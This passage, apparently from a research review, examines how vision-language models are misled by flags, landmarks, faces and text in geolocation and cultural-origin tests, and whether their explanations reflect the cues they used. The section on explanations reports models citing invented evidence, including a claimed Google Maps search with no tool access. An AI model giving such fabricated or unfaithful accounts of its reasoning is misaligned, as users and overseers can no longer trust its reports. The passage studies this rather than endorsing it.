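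Having models list the evidence did not reliably improve their scores. With the standard prompt, which asked only for coordinates, Gemini scored 36.90 on conflicting text and GPT-4o mini scored 20.35. When they had to list the evidence, Gemini gained about one point and GPT-4o mini lost about five. The other 18 models, including the strongest, answered only the standard prompt, so their results may not apply to a chatbot that explains its reasoning before it names a place.

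A warning had a clearer effect in *GeoContext*, which told models that the user's hint might be inaccurate and that they should base their answer mainly on the image. The models then followed the hint less often for every kind of photo, but their accuracy improved only when the photo was informative enough to replace the hint.

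## Flags, landmarks and faces that conflict with the object in the picture

A flag, a lantern or a passer-by's face can suggest a country without any writing. To test how easily such markers mislead models, several teams have shown models a dish, a garment or a musical instrument next to a marker from another country and asked where the object comes from, not where the picture was taken. Filipino adobo is Filipino wherever someone serves it, so a Brazilian flag behind the plate doesn't change the right answer. That makes errors easier to interpret than in geolocation, where a flag on a building is evidence of where the building stands.

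### Flags and landmarks beside a dish

Irawan, Hanif and colleagues describe a test called ConfusedTourist in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025). It covers 243 items (181 dishes, 38 garments and 24 instruments) from 57 countries by the paper's count, though the appendix lists 53. The researchers added a second country's flag, one of its landmarks, or both to each picture. This section calls the second country the intruding country.

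They did this in two ways. The simpler was to paste a small image over the photo, with flags at the top right and landmarks at the bottom left. They limited each image to a fifth of the photo's width and height, so it covers at most 4% of the picture. In the other, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image redrew the object as if it were in the intruding country, with the flag or landmark in the background.

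Irawan and colleagues chose some intruding countries by distance, using the nearest and the farthest from the item's own country. They chose others by how closely the written descriptions of their items resembled that of the original item. For example, Indonesian lemper and Japanese sushi are both rice dishes that cooks often wrap in leaves or seaweed.

The tests covered 14 model settings, eight using models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and six using open models. Pasted flags lowered average accuracy by up to 18.4 points, and pasted landmarks by up to 6.9. Generated scenes lowered accuracy by 17.34 points on average, compared with 8.43 for pasted images.

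The effects are much larger in some cases than these averages suggest. The next table shows how often models named the right country in eight of the settings when the pasted flag came from the farthest or the nearest country. The last two columns show the share of all answers that named the flag's country, calculated from the published accuracy and error figures.

| Model | Right country, no flag | Right, far flag | Right, near flag | Named far flag's country | Named near flag's country |
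|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 64.5% | 49.8% | 12% | 38% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 63.4% | 51.7% | 35.1% | 28% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 21% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 31.3% | 27% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 42% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 56% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 84% | 87% |
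| InternVL3.5-38B | 25.5% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 42% | 58% |

Qwen3-VL-8B named the flag's country in 84% of its answers even when that country was as far as possible from the object's own. GPT-5 with high reasoning did so in 12%, and its two-point loss of accuracy could be chance. The published image counts imply that each score with a flag rests on 211 pictures, so the margin of error is about seven points either way. When the flag came from a nearby country, all eight models lost too much accuracy for chance to explain.

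The flags also changed how the models identified the objects. GPT-4.1 correctly named 57.2% of items without a flag and 40.8% with the flag of the nearest country. A model may therefore reinterpret an object to fit the flag, as well as assign the wrong country to an object it has recognised.

Irawan and colleagues conclude that reasoning modes gave no significant protection, but their figures for flags make this doubtful. A near flag lowered GPT-5's score by about 17 points with high reasoning and 28 with minimal reasoning. A far flag lowered it by about 2 points with high reasoning and 12 with minimal reasoning. Generated scenes with flags show a smaller gap in the same direction. Reasoning made much less difference with pasted landmarks, which did little harm at either setting. This may be why the overall comparison showed no benefit.

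A model could also reasonably take a pasted flag for a caption if it has learned that menus, posters and web graphics often carry a small flag in the corner to label where a dish comes from. Generated scenes avoid this problem by putting the flag in the background. But a viewer who doesn't recognise the dish could still reasonably take the flag as a clue, since people photograph most dishes in the countries they come from. The clearest errors would be on items that the model had identified correctly without the flag, but Irawan and colleagues don't report those separately.

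### Errors that name the intruding country

The Chinatown experiment left out how many wrong answers named China. Irawan and colleagues did measure the equivalent for objects, as

distraction likelihood = P(the answer names the intruding country | the answer is wrong)

With a near flag, this figure was 91.7% for GPT-4.1 and 75.5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The measure alone can't show what caused the error, although the paper presents it that way, because a neighbouring country is often the most likely wrong answer even without the flag. Pasting in a landmark from the nearest country barely reduced GPT-5's accuracy, yet the model still named that country in about 14% of all its answers. Some of the 38% in the table are probably ordinary mistakes of this kind. Counting how often each model named the same country for the original photo would show how many.

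They also found that models were distracted more often where their accuracy was lower. Comparing models across 11 world regions, they report a strong correlation (−0.76) between country accuracy and distraction likelihood. This might suggest that flags mislead models mainly about cultures they have learned little about.

But accuracy and distraction likelihood are arithmetically linked. Suppose two models each identify 60 of 100 original photos correctly, and none of their 40 errors names the flag's country. If adding the flag makes the first model change ten correct answers to the flag's country, its accuracy falls to 50% and its distraction likelihood rises to 20% (10 of 50 errors). If the second model changes 40 correct answers this way, its accuracy falls to 20% and its distraction likelihood rises to 50% (40 of 80 errors). The second model is now both less accurate and more distracted,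 although the two were equally accurate on the original photos. To test whether poor knowledge makes models easier to mislead, the researchers would need to use accuracy on the original photos.

### Food in front of a foreign street

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *World in a Frame*, with settings closer to those of geolocation. They placed 247 dishes from 30 countries on a plain white background, then used image editors to set each one in front of streets and landmarks from five continents. In other pictures, they put a second dish beside the first. The full set, CultureMix, has about 23,000 images. They asked ten models to name the dish and the country most closely associated with it.

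Adding a foreign setting or dish lowered country accuracy by up to 14 points. On average, 15% of answers moved to the country of the added element and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. Backgrounds had much more influence than second dishes, and streets had about as much influence as landmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5 overall but switched to the added element's country more often.

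Unlike ConfusedTourist, CultureMix includes a control for clutter. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with an apple, a car, a pair of scissors and a teddy bear in place of the cultural elements. The cultural elements generally lowered Gemini's accuracy at least as much as these objects did, and made its answers less consistent. Clutter therefore accounts for only part of the harm.

The lack of such a control matters most for ConfusedTourist's generated scenes. When a landmark from the farthest country was added, GPT-5's accuracy at high reasoning fell from 66.7% to 53.1%. Only 16.2% of its errors named the landmark's country, so about 39% of all its answers named a third country, compared with at most 33% for the original photos. A pull towards the landmark can't directly explain that increase. The image generator may have altered the objects. Irawan and colleagues rated the naturalness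 of 130 generated pictures at 4.49 out of 5, but they didn't rate whether the dish was still recognisable.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model was easier to distract when its answers about a dish were already inconsistent. This supports the idea that weak knowledge makes models easier to mislead, and it is better evidence than the correlation in ConfusedTourist. Even so, models changed their answers in new settings for some dishes they had identified consistently on a white background.

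Distance had opposite effects in the two tests. In ConfusedTourist, markers from the nearest countries misled models most, while in CultureMix accuracy was lowest when the dish and the background came from different continents. The type of marker may explain the difference. A flag identifies a single country, and a model that already places a dish in West Africa can easily switch to the neighbouring country whose flag is shown. A street in a neighbouring country looks much like a street in the right one, so it may keep the model's answer in the right region.

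CultureMix's answer key credits karaage to Kenya, khachapuri to Sudan and char siu to Japan, although these dishes are usually considered Japanese, Georgian and Chinese. A model that gave the usual origins would be marked wrong. The figures for changed answers are more reliable, because they compare a model's answer with its own earlier answer, whether or not the earlier one was right.

Most of these pictures are synthetic, but Kim and colleagues also collected 100 real photos of two or more dishes on a table. Models did best when the dishes came from the same culture, worse when they saw only one dish cropped from the photo, and worst when the dishes came from different cultures. So the errors are not caused only by image editing, at least for pairs of dishes. The study did not include an equivalent check with real backgrounds.

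### Changing the people in the picture

Several of the CultureMix researchers had already tested whether the people in a photo affect how models interpret the rest of it. As Kim and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers started with real photos of cultural items from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They made four new versions of each photo, replacing the people in it with a person they had described to the image editor as African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian. They then asked models to name the country and the cultural markers.

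The models did worse after the person in the photo was edited, although kimchi is Korean regardless of who eats it. One of the four versions will often resemble the original person, such as the East Asian version of a Korean photo. That version can serve as a control for damage from the editing, so the relevant measure is how much worse the models do on the other three.

Irawan and colleagues criticise this approach because ethnic categories are subjective, so the results are hard to analyse objectively and groups may be treated unevenly. Their own generated scenes contain no people. Faces still matter in an enclave, where many people on the street may belong to the community whose signs are displayed there. The Chinatown experiment prompted models to examine pedestrians. A model that treated East Asian faces as strong evidence of an East Asian location would have been more likely to answer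 "China", but nobody has tested how much difference this makes.

### Countries that models name too often

Some wrong answers name neither the right country nor the one suggested by the conflicting cue. In ConfusedTourist, 9.1% of GPT-5's errors of this kind named India, 6.7% China and 3.0% Japan. India and China were also among the three most common for every other model. Irawan and colleagues suggest that these countries appear more often in training data, perhaps because they are popular with tourists. CultureMix shows a similar pattern for dishes on a white background. Models often assigned African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European and North American ones to the United States.

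Models fall back on these countries when identifying objects, much as they default to famous cities in geolocation, and this can raise scores in the same way. *IndiaCultureVL-Bench* tested four small open models on 100 generated images of Indian culture. The models' average rates of answering "India" ranged from 84% to 99.9%, but they often failed to name instruments such as the tabla or dishes such as butter chicken. They may have recognised a general Indian style, but every image was Indian, so a model that always answered "India" would have scored 100%.

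However, the defaults change with the background. When Kim and colleagues put the dishes in front of foreign backgrounds, wrong answers clustered around other countries, including Mexico and Japan. This makes the defaults harder to correct for, because a model's errors on plain pictures won't predict its errors on busy ones.

China's place on the list makes errors on Chinatowns harder to interpret. If a model places a Chinatown in Johannesburg in China, the lanterns may have caused the error, or the model may have been uncertain and defaulted to a country it often names. This is another reason to compare Chinatowns with ordinary streets in the same city.

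### From dishes to streets

The most reliable lesson for geolocation is that a small symbol can override a larger object the model would otherwise have identified, and that models differ greatly in how often this happens. The average effect of a flag on a dish doesn't predict the effect of a lantern on a street. A perfect model would ignore the setting in the object tests, but in geolocation the setting is most of the evidence.

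Some of these results have the opposite implication when the task is to guess location. The models in CultureMix relied on the street behind the dish more than on a second dish beside it. A model with the same habit would do well on photos of London's Chinatown, where the brickwork and buses indicate the right location and the lanterns suggest another. The tendency that caused errors about food could therefore help explain the high Chinatown scores. Pasted landmarks also had little effect in ConfusedTourist, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that masking landmarks could strongly change a model's guess about location.

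Kim and colleagues trained two open models on 5,000 of their mixed pictures to give the same answer about a dish whatever was behind it. Accuracy on single dishes with backgrounds rose from 5.65% to 8.59% for Ovis2.5-9B and from 2.14% to 4.16% for InternVL3-8B. But a model that learned to ignore backgrounds in general would be worse at working out where a photo was taken.

If models accept a neighbouring country's flag more readily than a distant country's, they may also mistake Bangkok's Chinatown for China more often than Lima's. Both models in the Chinatown experiment scored lower in Bangkok than in Lima, but this is very weak evidence because there were only ten images per city and no count of answers naming China.

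### Mistaking one East Asian culture for another

All of this assumes the model can link a marker to the right country. *When East Asia Loses Its Names* (2026) examined how models caption cultural artefacts from China, Japan and Korea. Models often attributed artefacts from less represented countries to a more dominant neighbour, which the paper calls the Neighborhood Effect. In other cases they replaced the country with a broader label such as "Asian", which it calls Cultural Generalization.

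The researchers traced the two errors to different stages of processing by following the probabilities of individual words through the model. They linked naming the wrong neighbour to errors in the early stages, where the model converts the picture into a form its language component can use. The vaguer labels arose more often in later layers of the language component, when the model was uncertain. If that is right, asking a model to reconsider might turn "Asian" into "Korean", but would be less likely to help when the model had encoded a Korean object as Chinese from the start.

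Models don't always confuse Korean culture with its neighbours'. In CultureMix, they identified the origin of Korean food particularly well. However, the eight Korean dishes include bibimbap and tteokbokki, which are famous abroad. A model may know such dishes individually without being able to recognise a Korean style in an unfamiliar object.

Style can also mislead models about objects from outside East Asia. *Pothen* (2026) tested models on museum objects, including an American butter pat, a small dish for serving butter. GPT-4.1-mini called it European, Qwen-VL-Max called it Japanese and Pixtral-12B called it Chinese. Potters copy foreign styles, much as restaurants do, so an object's appearance may reveal more about what the potter copied than about who the potter was.

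A model can also miss Chinese markers in a scene meant to be Korean. *CuRe* (2025) includes a generated picture of Chuseok, the Korean harvest festival. A human rater objected that the hairstyle and red lanterns were more Chinese than Korean, but Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the picture highly accurate, citing the traditional Korean dress.

In an enclave, such a mistake can produce several different answers. For a photo of Los Angeles's Koreatown, "Seoul" is an origin-country error. "Beijing" means that the model probably misread the markers and then also based the location on them. "Chinatown, Los Angeles" misreads the markers but names the right city, so city-level scoring counts it as correct. Similarly, a model may mistake Vietnamese lanterns or temple roofs in a Little Saigon for Chinese ones. Writing should help, because Korean script and Vietnamese accent marks look nothing like Chinese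 characters, but small or distant signs may be unreadable.

Real photos of Koreatowns and Little Saigons could be used to test for this confusion. Chinatowns wouldn't work, because the dominant neighbour is usually China itself. Generated images are also a problem. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found that image generators often put Chinese or Japanese writing into Korean scenes, so a model that answered "China" for a generated Koreatown might have read the signs correctly.

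## Whether a model can still place a scene after the marker is removed

The tests so far added a misleading marker to a picture and checked whether the model's answer changed to match it. Researchers can also remove a marker and check whether the model can still place the scene. A model that uses the whole scene should still name Bangkok after someone edits the lanterns and Chinese signs out of a photo of the city's Chinatown. A model that relies on one salient cue will use the next most salient one, which may not point to Bangkok. A model that has memorised the street should give the same answer as long as it still recognises the street, and so should one that defaults to famous cities, as long as it still recognises the country.

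### What a change in the answer means

Most removal tests take out a cue that points to the right place, such as a local shop sign. In *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, for example, all 20 models that Li and colleagues tested were less accurate once the real signs were gone. A careful person would also do worse without such a cue, so a drop in accuracy shows that the cue was useful to the model, but not that the model used it as a shortcut.

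In an enclave, the marker suggests the wrong country, so removing it should improve the guess, if it changes the guess at all. The most informative result would be a model that answers "China" with the lanterns in view and "Bangkok" without them, because the rest of the scene was evidently enough to identify Bangkok. Even then, the first answer may have been reasonable. Suppose the Chinese markers favour China over Thailand by 19 to 1 and everything else favours Thailand by 10 to 1. The combined odds are 1.9 to 1 for China, so a careful person would also guess China, then switch to Thailand once the markers were removed.

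An unchanged answer is just as hard to interpret, because several cues often carry the same information. Suppose that the odds are again 19 to 1 for China before counting any Thai evidence, that Thai script multiplies the odds of Bangkok by 600, and that a Bangkok taxi independently multiplies them by 200.

| Thai evidence in view | Odds |
|---|---|
| Script and taxi | about 6,300 to 1 for Bangkok |
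| Script only | about 32 to 1 for Bangkok |
| Taxi only | about 11 to 1 for Bangkok |
| Neither | 19 to 1 for China |

Removing only the script or only the taxi doesn't change the best answer. A researcher who removed one cue at a time might conclude that neither mattered, although the answer depends on at least one of them being present.

### Photos with and without text

In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro depend on visible text. They used street photos from 396 cities around the world and photos of shops, parks and other places in the United States, many from Google Maps users.

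| Photos and model | Right city, with text | Right city, without text | Median error, with text | Median error, without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World streets, o3 | 46.6% | 24.0% | 3.7 km | 186.9 km |
| World streets, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8% | 21.0% | 2.6 km | 110.6 km |
| US places, o3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 192.3 km | 248.7 km |
| US places, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% | 21.4% | 146.3 km | 167.1 km |

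The paper's text describes the losses on world streets as 22–28%, but these are percentage points. o3 lost 48% of its correct city answers and Gemini lost 57%. On the US photos, the relative losses were only about a quarter. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that text in these photos is often generic, such as the name of a chain. The language of a sign also gives little help in finding the location when every photo comes from one country.

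The jump in median error on world streets overstates the effect of removing text. Nearly half of the answers named the right city when text was visible, so the median answer was only a few kilometres off, but fewer than a quarter did without it, so the median answer named the wrong city. On the US photos, the median answer was in the wrong city even with text.

The models still did far better than chance without text. At least half of o3's answers on world streets were within about 187 km of the true location, so it often had roughly the right part of the world. In a photo of a wooded path in Echternach, Luxembourg, with no readable text, o3 relied on the ivy, a green handrail and a pastel house to guess Cochem, Germany, about 70 km away. Country scores would be more useful for judging origin-country errors, but the researchers don't report them for this test.

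It is also unclear whether the two columns cover the same photos. Li, Yu and colleagues call the test "text masking", but describe it as a comparison of images with and without text. In all four rows, the model's score on the full collection lies between its two scores in the table. This would happen if they split each collection into photos with and without text, and about four-fifths of the street photos had text. It could also happen if they masked only the photos that had text. If they split the collections, the type of scene probably explains some of the drop in score, since a street without signs is more likely to be a country road.

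To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues took 120 photos of commercial and recreational areas in South Korea, covered the key text by hand, and tested seven models on both versions of each photo. The next table shows how often five of the models came within 20 km of the true location.

| Model | Original photo | Key text covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 35.8% |
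| o3 | 42.5% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.0% | 21.7% |

For o3, the loss is two photos out of 120, compared with 18 for GPT-4o mini. The stronger models apparently found enough other evidence to place most of the scenes they had placed with text. But the prompt already gave the country as South Korea, so the test couldn't measure how much the models needed Korean script to identify it, which is the step where an enclave's signs would mislead a model.

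With the text covered, the two small models scored suspiciously low. The collection has equal numbers of commercial scenes from four groups of cities, and one group is Seoul alone. A model that answered "Seoul" every time would therefore score at least about 25%, which is more than either small model scored. Both had named Seoul very often on the full collection. The loss of text doesn't explain why they scored below that level. The covered patches themselves may have lowered their scores, but Wang and colleagues did not cover other parts of the photos for comparison.

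### When the main cue disappears

In the earlier example from Columbus, Ohio, a model gave the same answer without the Tiffany shopfront, which illustrates how other cues can be enough for a model to place a scene. Xu and colleagues say they saw this repeatedly, but they don't report how many answers stayed the same. Their tests of ways to hide a photo's location give an indirect estimate. The table shows o3's accuracy on 172 photos in the style of social-media posts after one cue was changed in different ways.

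| Change to the photo | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% |
| Cue removed | 95.6% | 22.1% |
| Cue blurred | 93.2% | 24.0% |
| White patch over cue | 95.5% | 25.4% |
| Cue replaced | 75.9% | 15.4% |
| False cue added | 71.4% | 13.2% |

o3 named the wrong country for only 2.3% of the original photos and 4.4% of those with the cue removed. If both scores cover the same photos, it must have named the right country both times for at least 93% of them. City answers were less stable, and the number of correct ones fell by nearly a quarter when the cue was removed.

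Replacing the cue or adding a false one harmed country guesses much more than removing it did. This fits a model that combines many cues, since the remaining ones would make up for a missing one. It also fits a model that relies on a single cue but switches to another when that one is gone. Removing several cues in turn could help distinguish these possibilities, but Xu and colleagues edited only one per photo.

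The figures may also overstate how well o3 can place a scene without its main cue, because Xu and colleagues favoured small cues. o3 itself proposed the cues, so the test depends on how well the model can identify what its own answers are based on.

### Four cues in Los Angeles

In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared several types of cue and controlled for how much of each image they removed. They used 9,085 street views from eight areas of Greater Los Angeles, including Koreatown, Hollywood and Santa Monica. Because CLIP does not write answers, it had to match each image to one of the eight areas.

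Without further training, CLIP was right 39.0% of the time. Lee and colleagues then adapted it in several ways. One of these, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed, and it raised accuracy to 78.4%. Lee and colleagues also used automatic detectors to find text, vehicles, vegetation and sky, removed one type at a time, and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The table shows how often each removal changed the LoRA version's answer on the 1,363 test images.

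| Removed | Answers changed | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 7.92% | 108 |
| Sky | 5.65% | 77 |
| Vehicles | 1.91% | 26 |
| Text | 1.83% | 25 |

Vegetation and sky usually fill much more of a street view than text does, and removing text has no effect on an image that contains none, so these figures don't show that trees matter more than signs. The measure also counts any change in the answer, even a correction. Lee and colleagues warn against ranking the cues by importance.

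Removing any one of the four cues changed less than a tenth of the adapted model's answers, while shuffling 16-by-16-pixel blocks of the images changed 43.2%. The model therefore depended on more than any one of those cues. But shuffling also breaks up objects, and it cut the original CLIP's accuracy on ordinary object photos from 89.7% to 33.9%. The 43.2% change therefore doesn't show that the adapted model was using the layout of the streets.

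The test also provides little evidence about how a model would do in new places. More than half of the test images came from the same spot as a training image, with the camera facing another way, and about 80% were within 50 metres of one. The sky in two such images could match because the camera car took them minutes apart. A model could then recognise an area partly by the weather on the day of the drive, which would be a shortcut in the strict sense. The study covers only one metropolitan area, and Lee and colleagues trained each version only once.

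There is no separate figure for the effect of removing text in Koreatown, so anywhere from none to all of the 25 images that changed could be from there. Even a separate figure wouldn't show whether a model mistakes Koreatown for Korea, because the eight options included "Koreatown" but not "Seoul". Korean signs pointed to the right answer in this test, but in an open-ended one they could lead a model to guess the wrong continent.

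### Separating the cue from the mask

For each removal, Lee and colleagues also removed a random area with the same number of pixels. The difference between the two gives a better estimate of the cue's effect:

effect of the cue = answers changed without the cue − answers changed without a random area of equal size

Suppose, using invented figures, that random masks changed 6.4% of answers when they were as large as the vegetation and 0.3% when they were as large as the text. Subtracting these from the raw rates would leave an effect of about 1.5 points for each cue, although the raw rates differ by a factor of four. Lee and colleagues plot their random-mask results without listing the values, and they treat them only as a reference.

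This control is necessary because a mask can change an answer by itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photos with parts blacked out. It recognised a flatworm in the full photo, but answered "crossword puzzle" when random squares were black, and "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" when other regions were. Its answers generally changed quickly, even when they covered the least relevant areas first.

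A vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches, performed much better when Jain and colleagues dropped the hidden patches completely instead of painting them black. Many vision-language models use transformers, but researchers who can reach a model only through a company's online interface can't drop patches, so they have to edit the picture. For o3, at least, Xu and colleagues found little difference between a white patch and a realistic fill. The country scores were nearly equal, and the city scores differed by only about six photos.

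A realistic fill causes a different problem. A patch over a sign shows that something is hidden, but a seamless edit makes it look as if there was never a sign. In the invented collection of lantern photos near the start, the absence of Thai script raised the odds for China from 19 to 1 to about 47 to 1. If a model reasoned the same way, removing the script would not only take away evidence for Bangkok but also make the edited wall evidence against Thailand.

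The shape of the random area also matters. If the mask is made of scattered pixels, filling them from neighbouring colours restores most of the picture, so almost any real cue looks important by comparison. If the same pixels are black, the pattern may disturb the model more than one solid block would. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that, for this reason, random removal can change a classifier's answer more than orderly removal. A fair comparison for a lantern would be a lantern-shaped area elsewhere in the same photo, with the same fill.

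Even a well-placed mask can leave part of the cue visible or cover too much. A lantern-shaped patch still looks like a lantern, while a large rectangle may hide other evidence. The masks of Zhou and colleagues have this second problem too. To address this, *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), a study of how models judge the positions of objects, repeats each removal with a slightly smaller and a slightly larger mask. It also replaces an equal number of randomly chosen patches as a control.

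If a photo contains four overlapping cues, researchers need 16 versions of it, including the original, to test every combination. Many shop signs in Chinatowns carry both Chinese characters and the local language, so researchers would also have to edit the two texts separately. Covering the whole sign would remove the misleading marker along with the text that helps identify the real location.

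## Whether a model's explanation shows which cues it used

Asking a vision-language model why it chose its answer takes much less work than editing every combination of cues in a photo, and most models will give a sensible list of evidence. But an explanation can be plausible, meaning that a reader would accept the evidence as a good reason for the answer, without being faithful, which requires that the evidence actually produced the answer.

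A model could give the same explanation for a location after reaching it in three different ways. Suppose it correctly places a photo of Bangkok's Chinatown and lists the Thai script on a shop sign among its cues. If it weighed the whole scene, the script was one of several cues that affected the answer. If it followed the most salient cue, the script may have decided the answer alone, with no effect from the other cues it listed. If it had memorized the street, it may have added the script afterwards to support an answer it already had.

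### Comparing models' explanations with those of experts

*GeoRC* contains 800 explanations by three expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a street view is from. One is Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, and the other two rank in the top 0.01% of players. All three explained the same 150 scenes, and they divided another 350 among themselves. They could choose their own evidence, but each point had to link a visible feature to the places where it occurs.

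Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Casapu used such evidence to narrow down a location. A white house with a red roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and what looked like eucalyptus trees suggested northern Portugal or Galicia. He chose Galicia because the road had flat, wide signposts, which are common in Spain but not in Portugal.

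The researchers asked nine models to locate the same scenes and list their evidence. A small language model then compared each list with an expert's. Precision measures how well the expert's points support the model's, and recall measures how well the model's points cover the expert's. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Source of the explanation | Right country | Agreement with experts (F1) |
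|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90.0–97.3% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4% | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Text model told the location but not shown the image | – | 18.1 |

The best models came close to the experts at locating scenes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country slightly more often than the weakest of the three experts. The comparison is approximate because the experts' percentages appear to cover only the 150 shared scenes, whereas the models were tested on all 500, and because the experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have.

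The gap in explanation scores is wider. Experts scored 56.7 against each other, because two people can locate a scene from different features, so that figure is a more realistic target than 100. The last row of the table gives a lower limit, using explanations from a language model that was given the city and country and invented features typical of the place. GPT-4.1 scored about two-thirds of the way from that limit to the experts' score.

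The small open models scored only slightly above the lower limit, which *GeoRC* interprets as a sign that they extracted very little from the images. But the text model was given the right location, while Qwen3-VL-8B named the wrong country for more than a third of the scenes. A model that names the wrong country will tend to describe the wrong features, so the comparison probably understates how much these models extracted.

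GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as any other model, but it had the lowest country accuracy of the five commercial models. It could evidently cite much of the evidence an expert would cite and still name the wrong country.

### Why agreement is not faithfulness

*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same benchmark and calls agreement with the experts "reasoning faithfulness". Agreement is better described as plausibility, because the scoring does not measure how the model reached its answer. If a model recognised a street from memory and then listed the features an expert would have noticed, it would score highly.

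The language model that scores the explanations isn't given the photo, so it treats a real feature that the expert left out much like an invented one. *GeoRC* also tested a judge that was given the photo, but its scores correlated less closely with those of human graders (0.50, against 0.69 for the judge without the photo).

Under the rules for human graders, two points agree if they describe the same feature, even if they link it to different regions. For an image of an enclave, "Chinese signs, so this is China" and "Chinese signs, so this is a Chinatown" could therefore count as a match, although only the first leads to an origin-country error.

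The experts' explanations also contain little about cultural markers. The published version of *GeoRC* counts 941 mentions of infrastructure, such as poles and bollards, 218 of language and only 84 of culture, the least common category. This is partly because markers such as lanterns are rare on random roads. Another 308 mentions are about things like the Street View car and its camera quality. Those clues help in the game but would be useless for a holiday photo, so a model that agreed with the experts on them would score well for using a shortcut.

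### Evidence that is not in the picture

Some explanations are clearly false. *GeoRC* reports that even the best models invented signs in particular languages and buildings from other countries. In a rural scene from India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant factory as a sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. Shown a Swiss road, GPT-5 described a blue plaque with red text in the style of the French word "PRIVÉ" and placed the scene in France.

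A correct answer can also come with a false explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a scene in Ukraine, but its explanation cited a Google Maps search that had supposedly confirmed the exact spot, although the model had no access to any tools. The researchers chose these cases from low-scoring explanations and don't report how often explanations contain invented evidence.

They conclude that models jump to an answer and then rationalise it, since the explanations tend to begin with the conclusion. But the prompt asked for the location first and the evidence second, so the order of the text is, on its own, weak evidence of the order in which the model worked things out.

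In a small test of image size, researchers gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a farm scene at full size. It answered North Dakota and cited the power lines as typical of rural North America. When they shrank the image to 256 by 256 pixels, it answered Kharkiv, in Ukraine, and cited the power lines again. Since both explanations cited the power lines, that cue alone can't explain why the model chose one place over the other. The researchers present this as evidence that models lose small details, and that loss may have changed the answer.

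### Explanations that leave out the deciding cue

An explanation can also be unfaithful because it is incomplete. In the Kano example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that the image had no definitive clue, then named the right Nigerian city. Huang and colleagues present this alongside a wrong answer from LLaMA-3.2-11B, for a photo of a woman with a phone on a wooded path near Los Angeles. The model described her pink T-shirt and white visor, the trees, and the mountains and valleys beyond. It suggested a national park or nature reserve, then answered Santa Barbara.

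Neither explanation is specific enough to support its answer. "Tropical" and "possibly African" fit hundreds of cities besides Kano, and LLaMA's description could fit hills on several continents. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on prior knowledge of places, but we can't rule out from the text alone that the models used visual details they didn't mention.

Two cases illustrate a gap between a model's explanation and its answer, but they don't show how large the gap is. To measure it, researchers could remove the place names from many explanations and ask another solver to guess the location from the text alone. If the solver named the model's city far less often than the model did, the explanations would be missing much of what determined the answers.

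Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, introduced biases through text or images and checked whether models mentioned them in their written reasoning. Models, including those specialised for reasoning, rarely mentioned subtle biases in the image. They mentioned explicit biases in the text more often. The study did not concern geolocation, but its results suggest that lanterns could influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

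Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that many models reasoned correctly and then abruptly changed their answer, which they suggest could be a warning sign of hidden bias. Given a photo of an enclave, for example, a model might list Thai number plates, Thai script and Bangkok taxis, then answer "Guangzhou". Such a case would deserve closer study, although the model might simply have made a mistake.

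### Scoring the clues in a model's reasoning

Qian and colleagues tried to score the reasoning behind answers to their location puzzles. In the source videos, people explained step by step how they had located each photo. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the visual clues from the videos, and seven doctoral students checked them, leaving 861 clues for 310 photos. For each photo, a judge decided which clues the tested model had used to narrow the options or support its conclusion.

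Some clues are more useful than others, so the researchers weighted them with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The weight of clue i is

wᵢ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! ÷ K!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where K is the number of clues, the sum runs over every set S of the other clues, |S| is the number of clues in S, and v(S) is the quality of the answer that someone could reach using S alone. In other words, the weight is the average improvement from adding the clue, taken over all the orders in which one could add the clues.

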